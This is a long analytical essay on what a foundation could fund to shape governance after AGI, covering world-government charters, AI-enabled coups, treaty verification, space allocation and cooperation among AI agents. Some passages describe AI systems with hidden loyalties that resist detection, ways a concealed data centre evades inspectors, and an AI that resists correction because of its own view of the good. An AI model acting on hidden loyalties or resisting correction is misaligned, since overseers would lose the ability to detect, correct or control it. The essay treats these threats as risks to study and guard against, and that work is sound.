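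Fixed votes would stop a country from gaining control by creating millions of digital citizens, and weighting them by size would keep small countries from having far more power per person than large ones. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that these aims conflict. If two countries start with equal populations and votes, and one grows by 1% a year while the other stays the same, each vote in the growing country will represent about 145 times as many people after 500 years. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a constitution could instead restrict AI voters directly, by capping their combined share of the vote, limiting how fast they reproduce, or denying the vote to any AI built to serve a particular person.

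Finally, countries outside the project need a reason not to sabotage it. Under the draft treaty, those that agreed not to attack members or train very large models without permission would get cheap access to AI, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Outside countries that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. Of the six terms, this one is the hardest to make credible, because nobody could enforce the promise once the project was strong enough to disarm everyone. An outside government might reasonably ask for something it could control, such as data centres on its own territory.

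All six terms could do harm if the forecast is wrong. Forethought thinks most of the benefit comes from giving the project a monopoly on AGI while preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. But a monopoly makes a world government more likely, so a foundation that helps set up the monopoly may create the government it was only trying to improve.

### How much the founders themselves matter

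MacAskill argues for paying attention to who is in charge. Suppose the future goes well only if humanity gets five separate questions right, such as what rights AI systems should have and who should own the stars. If different people decide each question independently, each with a 50% chance of getting it right, the chance of getting all five right is about 3%. A single decision-maker who would get either all five right or all five wrong could have a much better chance, such as 40%.

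This assumes that good judgement about one question is a reliable sign of good judgement about the others, which is doubtful when the questions are so different. The arithmetic also leaves out the possibility of correcting mistakes. Five groups that could fix their mistakes would do much better than 3%, while a single ruler who got everything wrong might prevent anyone from fixing the mistakes. MacAskill himself doubts that people can reliably identify responsible leaders, or know that those leaders would behave well with so much power. He also wants people with a variety of moral views to keep some power, so that better arguments still have a chance to persuade people.

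Funders can influence who leads without choosing a ruler. Journalists can expose bad behaviour by politicians and AI companies. AI researchers have influence through their choice of employer, but they will lose most of it once AI does their research, so supporting researchers who leave a reckless company is worth more now than later.

### Stopping a small group from seizing power

A coup could make even an excellent charter irrelevant. Past coups needed people to carry them out, and those people could refuse. *How to make the future better* summarises a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, which describes three ways AI could remove the need for their cooperation. AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader, they could have loyalties that nobody else can detect, or a small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or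 weapons design.

A founding charter could include several of the remedies. It could require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and limit what even senior executives can do with the models. Other measures would spread power, for example by buying military AI from several companies and letting more than one branch of government oversee it. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that she was excited about giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems.

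Buying from several companies makes a coup harder only if plotters need to control most of the military's AI. Suppose plotters have an independent 10% chance of corrupting each of three suppliers' systems. If they need two of the three, their chance of success is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. But if any one is enough, their chance rises to 27%. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that a few battalions have sometimes carried out a coup by persuading other forces not to intervene. So the other suppliers' systems protect against a coup only if they can and would act to stop it, rather than just stay out of it.

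In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe four kinds of defence against hidden loyalties. Developers can secure the computers on which they build models, check the training data, test the finished models and monitor them in use. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four seriously underdeveloped and don't expect the market to pay for enough research. They want the American government to organise mock attacks, write voluntary security standards, help companies share information about threats and fund new research programmes.

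These defences are worth funding, but they wouldn't stop every coup. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes. If a president openly and legally ordered an AI system to obey only the president, the system would still meet that definition. Preventing that takes rules about what the people in charge may authorise, but Hadshar warns that powerful people might remove safeguards that got in their way. Safeguards that several institutions can each enforce would be harder to remove.

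Hadshar knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and even fewer working on it full time. A small foundation could therefore expand the field noticeably. But she thinks badly executed plans could backfire, and for now she advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly.

### Who chooses the values of an AI enforcer?

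If AI systems are going to enforce a constitution, how they interpret it may matter as much as its text. The companies that build AI models now choose the models' values. A company typically writes a constitution for its model, trains the model to follow it, and can revise it without a public vote. Under the draft treaty, choosing the AI's values would become a major decision, and one of the limits would be that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person.

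The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, completely rejects mass surveillance and mass propaganda by democracies against their own people. He also worries that autonomous weapons might leave too few "fingers on the button". Both concerns would be relevant to a world government's charter. But he considers the same tools legitimate against foreign autocracies, and under a world government there would be no foreign states. The charter would have to settle whether a rebellious region counted as part of the public or as an enemy.

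MacAskill would like AI systems to be uncertain about ethics and to aim at whatever turns out to be good, rather than at a fixed list of values. An AI with a slightly wrong list would try to preserve it, whereas one that reasons about ethics in a slightly wrong way might correct itself. He doubts that companies will build AI like this, because they want models that behave predictably and avoid controversy. He also accepts that this approach could conflict with human control of AI, since a system with its own view of what is good has a reason to resist correction.

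AI systems in different jobs may need different values. An AI adviser to a parliament can safely question the parliament's aims, because members can ignore the advice. An AI police force that acted on its own moral conclusions would be much more dangerous, even if most of those conclusions were right. A funder could therefore support reflective AI advisers and narrow, predictable AI enforcers, and insist that human institutions keep the power to replace both.

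### Keeping the government correctable

The founders will make mistakes, so they could do a lot of good by making those mistakes easy to fix. One way is to give laws an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, and MacAskill, in *How to make the future better*, suggests that major new laws should lapse unless the legislature renews them. Opponents of a bad law could then end it by blocking its renewal, instead of having to win a vote to repeal it.

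Expiry dates endanger good laws too. If a bill of rights had a 95% chance of renewal every 20 years, it would have only an 8% chance of surviving 1,000 years without a lapse. Expiry dates make more sense on offices, emergency powers and grants of resources than on protections for individuals. The charter also has to specify what happens if the deadline passes without a new agreement, because otherwise whoever controls the AI systems will probably stay in charge.

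Competition from outside has sometimes helped countries reform. Two possible examples come from a LessWrong post on the risks and benefits of world government. Britain might not have become more democratic in the 19th century without revolutionary France, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe might not have fallen if so many of their people had been unable to leave. Bostrom suggests keeping a variety of societies inside a world government. Its founders could do this by giving regions their own laws, courts and AI systems, and giving everyone the right to move between them. But a region could not protect its autonomy for long if the central government could switch off the region's computers.

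The right to leave might conflict with another of MacAskill's proposals. He suggests new laws could ban travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, so that nobody claims other star systems before humanity has decided how to share them. A world government would make that decision alone, so the same law could trap people who wanted to escape its rule. Its founders could keep both protections by restricting claims to resources while guaranteeing small groups the right to leave.

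Dissenters also need ways to find each other and to learn what the government is doing. MacAskill would fund communication tools that are hard to censor even with advanced AI, and AI advisers that help citizens defend their rights. Hadshar imagines people who ask their AI advisers about a dangerous merger and hear persuasive arguments for it, because the merging companies built most of the advisers. Independent advisers would therefore need their own funding and computing power.

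### Aiming for a good starting point

A foundation might also try to avoid choosing a permanent order. MacAskill uses the term "viatopia" for an intermediate society that is well placed to reach a wonderful future, even if nobody yet knows what that future should look like. It would have material abundance, little risk of catastrophe, many open options and better ways of making collective decisions. More formally, its expected value would be at least half that of guaranteeing the best feasible outcome.

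Goldstein and Salib worry that a threshold like this could justify a coup. Suppose a small group with good values could try to seize power and steer society forever. The attempt has a 20% chance of producing a society worth 50% of the best possible outcome. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly produce one worth 45%. The coup is worth only 10% on average, but it offers the only chance of reaching viatopia.

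The example is a good reason not to treat the threshold as a goal that justifies any means. But MacAskill defines viatopia by expected value, and a society about to gamble on this coup has an expected value of only 10%, so the example doesn't show that viatopia requires a coup. Someone who wants viatopia can still choose the option with the highest expected value. Political movements often simplify their goals, though, so funding the individual features of viatopia would be safer than funding a campaign for a single ideal.

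Ord and MacAskill make a related proposal, called the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, deciding what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib point out that even 3% annual growth would make the economy more than 350 times larger in 200 years. They ask whether people could prepare for such a change without first blocking it, perhaps by banning AI development and space settlement. If the long reflection only means that people keep debating and revising their views, free societies have been doing it for centuries.

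Superintelligent AI might do the thinking in an hour, but Goldstein and Salib argue that society would still have to choose between forcing people to accept the answer and letting the AI try to persuade them. They doubt that persuasion would do much if the AI's conclusions were very different from what most people believe.

Their objection is weaker against a narrow version of the proposal, in which society allows growth, research and most uses of AI but postpones a few irreversible acts, such as claiming other star systems. Even so, the authority enforcing the delay would need to be strong enough to restrain everyone and still willing to give up its power at the end. The long reflection therefore still faces the problem of designing a world government, and may depend on solving it.

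### A competent government with the wrong goals

Most of these investments would make a world government more capable as well as safer, but Hanson thinks greater capability could be dangerous. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he imagines a world government run by futarchy, his system of governing through betting markets. If its goal were to survive as long as possible while keeping its residents happy, it might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging. Meanwhile, its culture could drift until the population gradually died out, even though people lived comfortably.

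In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson thinks weak government may be one reason societies have competed so much, and that competition removed customs that didn't work. More competent government could replace much of this competition. Places with good goals might then improve quickly, while places with bad ones would get worse faster. He expects this variation between places to help in the long run, though the transition might be painful.

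That reassurance depends on there being many societies, so that others can take over if some choose badly and decline. A single world government has only one set of goals at a time. Hanson's warning doesn't depend on his view that competition produces healthy cultures, which is debatable because competition can also produce futures that almost nobody wants. Better forecasting and voting systems help a government pursue its goals, whatever they are, so a foundation that pays for them should also pay for ways to question and change those goals.

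### The case for trying to prevent it

Someone who finds these safeguards unconvincing might prefer to resist unification altogether. The LessWrong post predicts that a world government would reduce the danger from nuclear war, pandemics and new technology, but it counts a permanent tyranny as a disaster on the scale of extinction. The case for resisting then depends on whether unification would cause more disasters than it prevents.

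As a made-up example, suppose that unification would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. If a divided world that survives always turns out well, it has an 80% chance of a good future. A unified world has a 90% chance of surviving, so it does better only if its risk of permanent tyranny is below about 11%. If a tenth of surviving divided worlds turn out terribly, for example because competition ruins them, that threshold rises to 20%.

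There is little evidence about the risk of tyranny. From an informal look at history, the post's author suspects that dictatorships are not very stable, that governments are most likely to get worse just after a violent or dramatic change, and that severe deterioration becomes unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. If that is right, a world government founded peacefully would be much safer than one founded by conquest, though these patterns may not hold for a government with an AI army, which no past government had.

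MacAskill also wants to prevent any single country from dominating the world after AGI. One way would be for other democracies to build more of the world's advanced chips and data centres, which would give them bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. He acknowledges that such efforts could feed an international arms race. They could also fail by stopping only the careful contenders. If democracies chose not to build a dominant AGI project and a dictatorship went ahead, a world government might still form, and its founders would be much worse.

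## What is worth funding if many powers will last

If several powers last, the founding of any one government won't settle the future. Governments will make many agreements over the centuries, and a funder that fails to improve one can try again with the next. Each power will also spend its own resources on its own aims, so people's influence on the future will be roughly proportional to the share of power held by those with the same values.

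Let *s*ᵢ be each power's share of the world's resources and *v*ᵢ how well it uses them, where 1 is the best possible use. Let *T* be what the powers gain by dealing with each other, and *L* what they lose through war, threats and races. The value of the future is then roughly

*V* = Σ*s*ᵢ*v*ᵢ + *T* − *L*

Suppose a foundation persuades a power with 10% of all resources to use them better, so that its *v* rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The value of the future as a whole then rises by 0.01. If a great war would reduce that value by 0.5, cutting the probability of war from 20% to 18% would raise the expected value by the same amount.

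Governments will probably spend too little on *T* and *L*, because a power with a tenth of the world's resources gets only about a tenth of the benefit when the world becomes safer for everyone. An outside funder can make up some of the difference, though it can't make governments sign treaties. It can also usually wait for a good opportunity, except where a decision would fix each power's share of resources, as the first division of space might.

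### What inspectors can check

Rivals often fail to agree because neither can see what the other is doing. Most research on AI verification focuses on chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

Inspectors could already do a lot with chips they know about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready to use, although it takes a lot of labour and isn't continuous. Many better tools don't exist yet, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors with enough physical access can often manage without them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

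New chips are also fairly easy to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

Hidden data centres are the weak point. The world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but has located the buildings for only 15%, and that it looked only for large sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment stands out in satellite images. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 chips looks like that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

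Whether small sites matter depends on the rule. Draft agreements would cap the number of operations in a training run at anything from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, a hidden site would reach these limits as follows:

| Limit on a training run | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
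| 10²⁵ operations | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |

A loose limit would therefore be much easier to enforce than a strict one. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out well-concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and the largest of those could reach even 10²⁷ operations in about ten months. Better training methods will also lower the safe limit, because the same abilities will take fewer operations.

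Limits on AI research are harder to enforce than limits on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) reports that developing around half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s, about one server. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms for verifying limits on research and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, both of which could start now, would be best at exposing secret projects. An American scheme that rewards people for reporting financial misconduct has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview many of the people able to advance frontier AI, who at present number only in the thousands or tens of thousands. Interviews may help less once AI systems do the research, because a secret project may then need only chips and no human researchers.

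AI agreements face other obstacles. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) warns that current chips may not be secure against determined states and that AI abilities are growing faster than evaluators can test them. *Verification for International AI Governance* expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons. Even if a government proves that it kept to a technical limit, this might not have made anyone safer, a problem that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) leaves for separate analysis.

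The case for funding this work soon is fairly strong. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a draft treaty led by the United States and China. Its drafters believe it would be technically sufficient today but expect it to become less effective as AI methods improve. A funder could pay for tools to check how chips are used, and for trials in which two rival governments inspect each other's sites. Koopmanschap and Barten don't model these mutual inspections, which may be the hardest step.

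### Does AI favour defence?

Defensive technology can help even when rivals refuse inspections. A country that can stop an attack has less reason to strike first, and it can reject a harmful practice without fearing that a less scrupulous neighbour will conquer it. Vaccines and secure software also protect people whether or not their governments trust each other.

Much of the relevant technology helps both attackers and defenders, however, and cyber security in 2026 is a good test of which side benefits first. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 flaws recorded that year by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but if that share holds while the total doubles, the number they exploit doubles too.

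Repairs of software flaws have been uneven. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any previous full year, according to Krebs on Security. The record is much worse for flaws that Anthropic's AI found in other people's software, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

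An attacker can use a software flaw as soon as they find it, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and get everyone to install it. A foundation that wants to help defence should therefore pay for repairs, especially to free software with few maintainers, before it pays for more searching for flaws.

These figures don't show that attackers will keep the advantage. A repaired flaw usually stays repaired, and engineers have built a small operating-system core, seL4, with mathematical proofs that its parts stay isolated from each other. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in November but said good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen, according to CyberScoop. So 2026 looks like a dangerous transition that could still end with defence ahead. This experience with software provides little evidence about missiles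 or star systems, where defenders can't fix a weakness by installing an update.

### Getting AI agents to cooperate

Powers may increasingly leave their negotiations to AI agents, so a funder might try to make those agents better at reaching and keeping deals. Two experiments from 2026 give some idea of what works.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six AI models play four games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. In its prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and recorded over 50,000 decisions.

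They then added arrangements that might support cooperation. Players could meet repeatedly, see a new partner's record, let a mediator with a published plan decide for them, or sign a contract that moved points between them. A contract might require a defector to give the other player 1.5 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1.5 points instead of 3, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

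In the table, 0% means everyone defected and 100% means everyone fully cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which users switch to the models that score best.

| Arrangement | Average result | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with the partner's record and those of its past partners | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, with the partner's record only | 32% | Not tested |
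| Repeated meetings | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Selection made things worse when nothing supported cooperation, but it nearly eliminated defection under the last three arrangements. This is encouraging for anyone worried about an evolutionary future, because it suggests competition between AI agents can reward cooperation under the right rules.

But the experimenters enforced the rules. A contract works in the game because defectors lose points, and nobody has that kind of power over the great powers. Repeated meetings can sustain cooperation without an enforcer, but only if the players are likely enough to meet again. With the payoffs above, a player who expects the other to stop cooperating for good after one betrayal should cooperate only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. In the experiment it was 80%. A power about to gain a decisive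 strategic advantage might think others are much less likely than that to ever be able to punish it.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studied promises that take time to keep. Two copies of the same model moved across a four-by-four board of red and blue squares, and each move used up a chip of the matching colour. One player began with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, so they often had to supply chips for each other's moves. They could promise to do so and later refuse. Across six models and 80 boards, they broke 32% of these promises on average, with individual models ranging from 1% to 94%.

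The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract that a computer program would carry out. The average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help to finish, the weaker player's score rose by 68% and the stronger player's didn't change significantly.

The form of the contract also mattered. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished 61% of the time without a contract and 79% with one written in code. With a contract in ordinary language, interpreted by another AI model, both finished 46% of the time. Players with this kind of contract seem to have relied on it too much and stopped making the extra trades they needed.

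Treaties are written in ordinary language, so this result deserves a follow-up. All the agents in both experiments are weaker than the best available in late 2026. A funder could pay to repeat the tests with current models, unequal partners and no neutral enforcer.

### Keeping threats from going wrong

Better bargaining could also make it easier to extort concessions. Suppose a threatener gains *d* if its target gives in, and loses *c* if it has to carry out the threat. If the target gives in with probability *p*, threatening pays when

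*p* > *c*/(*c* + *d*)

With *d* = 10 and *c* = 40, the target must be more than 80% likely to give in. If AI weapons cut *c* to 5, that threshold falls to 33%. Precise ways of doing harm that lower *c* could therefore make threats more common.

A country can discourage threats by convincing others that it will never give in. But its rival may already have committed itself to punishing any refusal, perhaps by automating the punishment. Each policy is sensible alone, but together they mean the punishment is carried out, which both sides wanted to avoid. Rivals could agree not to make such commitments automatic, and to tell each other about any commitment before it takes effect.

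In 2018 the researcher Tobias Baumann proposed another safeguard, which he called a surrogate goal. An AI negotiator would be given the goal of preventing something harmless, such as the creation of a certain meaningless object, and would give it as much weight as its own people's safety. Someone could then threaten the negotiator by threatening to make the object, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. For this to work, the other side would have to believe that the negotiator really had this goal, and find the threat at least as easy to carry out as one against people. The idea is a long way from use between governments, but research on it is cheap.

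Ordinary accidents matter as well. If a warning system gives one serious false alarm a year and officials dismiss 99% of them, the chance of getting through a century without a mistaken attack is 37%. If they dismiss 99.9%, the chance rises to 90%. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. AI systems that react in seconds would leave less time for a call, so a funder might support rules that require a delay and a human decision before any major attack.

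Powers could also agree to slow an arms race. MacAskill suggests in *How to make the future better* that the United States could pledge to limit how much new electricity generation it builds each year, keep its promise, and hope that China does the same. Power stations take years to build and are hard to hide, so each side could respond before the other gained much by cheating. Progress in AI software would be much harder to observe, and MacAskill is pessimistic about enforcing limits on it.

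### Who gets the stars?

Few investments could affect the powers' shares as much as rules for dividing space, if the first owners tend to keep what they get.

The simplest rule is that whoever arrives first becomes the owner. It requires little agreement, because powers only have to respect each other's existing claims. But it also encourages a race. In a standard economic model, each power's share of the prize equals its share of total spending on the race. With *n* equal powers, together they spend

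(*n* − 1)/*n*

of the prize's value. Five powers would waste 80% of what they were racing for.

Powers could bid for stars at auction instead of racing to claim them. The richest would still win most of the stars, but the proceeds could be shared equally among everyone, so even countries that won nothing would be paid. Somebody would have to run the auction and stop powers that hadn't bought any stars from taking them.

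Equal shares would protect those who are behind, but the parties would have to decide who gets a share. Dividing equally by country would give Monaco as much as India, while dividing equally by person would favour whoever could create the most digital people, unless the rules fixed the list of recipients in advance.

Goldstein and Salib prefer clear, individual property rights over medium-sized pieces of space, which could include rights for whoever arrives first. They think common ownership would give people too little reason to use resources well, and that equal division would leave too many small owners to negotiate with.

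Goldstein and Salib's objection to equal shares isn't very convincing for space. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so equal shares among eight billion people wouldn't be small: each person would get about a dozen stars. Goldstein and Salib also expect AI to make bargaining very easy. If it does, they acknowledge, people can trade their way to an efficient outcome from almost any starting point. Efficiency is then no strong reason to let the fastest power take everything, and the division can be based on fairness.

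A reasonable compromise would be to auction most star systems, share the proceeds equally per person and reserve some systems for later generations. Powers that expect to win the race may never accept this, but powers might agree to it before anyone knows who will be ahead.

MacAskill thinks governments don't take such proposals seriously because they consider rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely within the next few decades. He suggests rules that would apply only if an intelligence explosion began, or if the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. A government that expects neither event gives up little by agreeing. American policy now gives private companies a lot of freedom to extract space resources, so a funder could start with legal work on what the Outer Space Treaty permits.

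### The case for markets and democracy

Goldstein and Salib think the institutions that rich democracies already have could govern even the far future. If they are right, a foundation should spend more on adapting markets and elections than on inventing replacements.

Goldstein and Salib argue first that markets collect information that no planner can get. People often don't know what they would give up for something until they see a price and have to choose. A superintelligent planner could process this information better than today's computers, but it would still need people to make the choices that reveal it. Markets also reward people for putting resources to better use and for inventing things. They expect some familiar market failures to shrink, because AI would make fraud easier to detect and people who expected to live for thousands of years would care more about the distant future.

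The argument for democracy depends partly on what leaders must do to stay in power. Suppose the leader of 1,000 people can spend 100 units on a public project worth 1 unit to each person, or give the money to supporters. A leader who needs only ten supporters can give them 10 units each, which is worth more to them than the project. A leader who needs 501 could give them only about 0.2 units each, and would do better to build the project. Neither AI nor space obviously changes this incentive.

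Elections also make promises more believable. A rich elite that fears a revolt can promise to share its wealth, but it may break that promise once the danger passes. If the elite gives the poor the vote, they can keep taxing it. Voters can also remove a bad government without knowing which policy would have been best. Goldstein and Salib think this ability to correct mistakes becomes more valuable as the future gets less predictable and rulers live longer. They accept that democracy's other claimed advantage, pooling what many voters know, may matter less once AI makes forecasts very accurate.

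If AIs could vote, copies of a single system could soon outnumber all the human voters. Whoever could afford the most computing power could then buy an election, and leaders would no longer need broad support. Besides capping or excluding AI votes, Goldstein and Salib suggest giving every new AI voter randomly varied political views or some basic liberal values. They would put many such rules in the constitution, where an ordinary majority couldn't change them.

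With random variation, somebody still has to choose the range of views, and that choice could decide elections. Caps on AI votes are easier to check, but they might be unjust if AI systems have interests of their own. Goldstein and Salib would also give legal rights and duties to AI systems that have their own goals, so that those systems would have something to lose by breaking the law.

These arguments are more persuasive about life inside a country than about relations between countries. Markets need somebody to enforce contracts, and elections need somebody to count the votes and make the loser leave office. Independent powers have nobody above them to do these things. Good domestic institutions might make those powers more peaceful, but the powers would still need treaties and defences.

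### Gradual disempowerment

A stable democracy might stop serving its people even if there is no coup or war. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that once AI does most work better than humans, employers would no longer need human workers, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens. Redistribution could keep people from starving, but AI systems would control a growing share of the economy and make more of its decisions, so markets would increasingly serve AI-driven activities instead of human wants.

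Goldstein and Salib reply that voters would demand much more than subsistence. If taxes gave ordinary people a large share of the wealth, they would still be the economy's main customers, and companies would still have to make what they wanted.

They also dispute the comparison with states funded by oil. Those governments can ignore their citizens because the state owns the oil and needs few people to extract it. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners to pay. Norway has also remained democratic despite its great oil wealth. And human wages might not collapse, since people could still do work that AI systems would do better but had no spare capacity for.

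The reply is strong as long as elections really control the government, but weaker once AI systems can replace the police, soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order. Goldstein and Salib think AI owners could pressure the state by shutting down production, but they say a democracy could easily expropriate a single company that owned all the AI. A government strong enough to do that might not fear the owners much.

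Competition between powers adds a problem that their reply doesn't address. They acknowledge that heavy redistribution would slow growth. If two countries started with equally large economies and redistribution made one grow a percentage point a year more slowly, its economy would be about 37% the size of its rival's after a century and 5% after three. Its voters might be content with that, but they would stay in charge only if the rival couldn't conquer the country. Broad ownership of AI, independent courts and human control of the police are therefore worth funding alongside good defences.

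### Many cultures behind strong walls

Some people would like lasting pluralism for its own sake. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a framework in which people could form many different communities and move between them. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) asks how such a framework might work after AGI.

What is worth funding depends on how well each culture preserves itself and how easily people and ideas can cross its borders. If borders are open and cultures are weak, one culture might absorb all the others, perhaps with the help of AI-written propaganda. If every border is closed, bad societies can last as long as good ones, and nobody can leave them. Ramsahoye wants strong cultures with open borders, and wants people who dislike all the existing communities to have a right to found new ones. AIs could represent each culture in a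 common parliament.

Ramsahoye proposes a democratic world federation that protects the right to leave and contains cultures that try to take over the others. This would need a lot of central power, and a federation that could do both even against its strongest member would be a singleton. A funder who expects independent powers to last could support weaker versions, such as agreements between willing countries to admit each other's citizens, or new cities with their own laws.

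Defensive technology also has a serious drawback. Filters that keep out foreign propaganda can keep out the truth, and a border that stops invaders can stop refugees. Strong defences would protect dictators from democratic neighbours as well as democracies from dictators. A funder can limit this harm by choosing defences that protect individuals directly, such as vaccines and private communication, over those that only a government can control. Dictators would still benefit from some of the defences that protect individuals.

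Better agreements can do similar harm by making bad terms last. Wyse and colleagues also let their players sign contracts to transfer points at the end of the game, and on 39% of boards only one player received any points from the other. The program would enforce such a deal as reliably as a fair one. AI that enforced treaties could permanently bind a weak country to terms it had accepted during one bad year, or stop everyone from helping people whose government abused them.

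Expiry dates would help, but they bring back part of the commitment problem, because a power that expects to grow stronger can wait and then demand more. A treaty could instead make its ban on attacks permanent and let only its terms on trade and resources expire. The weaker country would then keep its protection while it negotiated for better terms.

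## How to choose when the forecast is uncertain

A foundation can often make a good grant without deciding whether one government or many powers will last. It only needs to know whether the probability it gives to world government is above or below a threshold, which depends on how much good each grant would do in each future.

### One decision, worked through

Suppose a foundation can fund only one of three proposals: designing a charter for a world government, developing tools for verifying treaties between rivals, or doing work that helps in either future. Let *p* be the probability of a lasting world government, and 1 − *p* the probability that many powers last instead. The payoffs are illustrative.

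| Proposal | Lasting world government | Many lasting powers | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter design | 8 | 1 | 1 + 7*p* |
| Verification tools | 2 | 6 | 6 − 4*p* |
| Work useful in both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Verification is the best choice when 6 − 4*p* is more than 5, which means *p* is below 25%. Charter design is best when 1 + 7*p* is more than 5, which means *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. Between these values, the foundation should fund work that is useful in both futures. Two trustees who put *p* at 30% and 55% should therefore vote for the same grant.

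The range is this wide only because the shared work is worth 5. Without it, the foundation would switch from verification to charter design at *p* = 5/11, or about 45%, where each is worth about 4.2, so shared work worth only 4 would never be the best choice. If payoffs are proportional to spending, splitting the grant by putting 4/11 into charter design and the rest into verification guarantees about 4.2 in either future, which is still less than 5. Splitting makes more sense if the first dollars in a field do much more good than later ones.

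A better forecast would also be valuable. At *p* = 40%, the best grant is worth 5. If the foundation could find out which future was coming, it would have a 40% chance of getting 8 and a 60% chance of getting 6, for an average of 6.8. A perfect forecast would therefore be worth 1.8, though real research would be worth much less, and nothing if its results arrived after the founding.

In *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*, MichaelA (2021) thinks people who don't prioritize the distant future sometimes overlook that they could first fund research into what works. A reply to his post objects that such research may never identify a reliably good long-term project, because nobody gets feedback from the distant future, and that it may also help people with bad aims.

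### Which work helps in both futures?

Preventing an AI takeover is the strongest candidate, since neither a charter nor a treaty would be much use if an AI system took control from the people who signed it. But it may help less under a world government, because techniques that keep AI under control would also give a world dictator loyal police. In a world of many powers, the same techniques could help rivals trust a machine to enforce their treaties. The payoffs might therefore be 4 under a world government and 6 under many powers, instead of 5 in each. Takeover prevention would then beat verification at any *p* above zero and lose to charter design only when *p* was above about 56%.

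Preventing coups is a less certain case. A coup in a world government puts everyone under the coup's leaders, while a coup in one of five equal powers directly affects only a fifth of the world's resources. If a foundation can work in only one country, a programme worth 8 under a world government might be worth only 1.6 with five powers, which is close to the result for charter design. Safeguards that other countries copy would do better, because each of the five powers has its own risk of a coup. Tests for hidden loyalties in AI systems might spread, but advice on one country's military law probably would not. A coup in the country that leads in AI could also turn many powers into one.

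Better collective judgement could help both the founders of a world government and the negotiators of a treaty. In a reply to *Against Maxipok*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argues that most of the value of the future depends on whether humanity reflects thoroughly and what share of its resources it then uses in line with its conclusions. A single government might follow those conclusions completely or ignore them. With several powers, persuading one of them would secure at least part of the benefit. This is a good reason to count work on collective judgement as useful in both futures, provided that it helps people question their aims rather than only achieve them.

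### Grants that change the odds

So far, *p* has been independent of the grant, but some grants would change it. Let *W* be the value of a future with a lasting world government and *M* the value of one with many lasting powers. If a grant adds *a* to one and *b* to the other, and raises *p* by a small amount Δ, it is worth about

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* + Δ(*W* − *M*)

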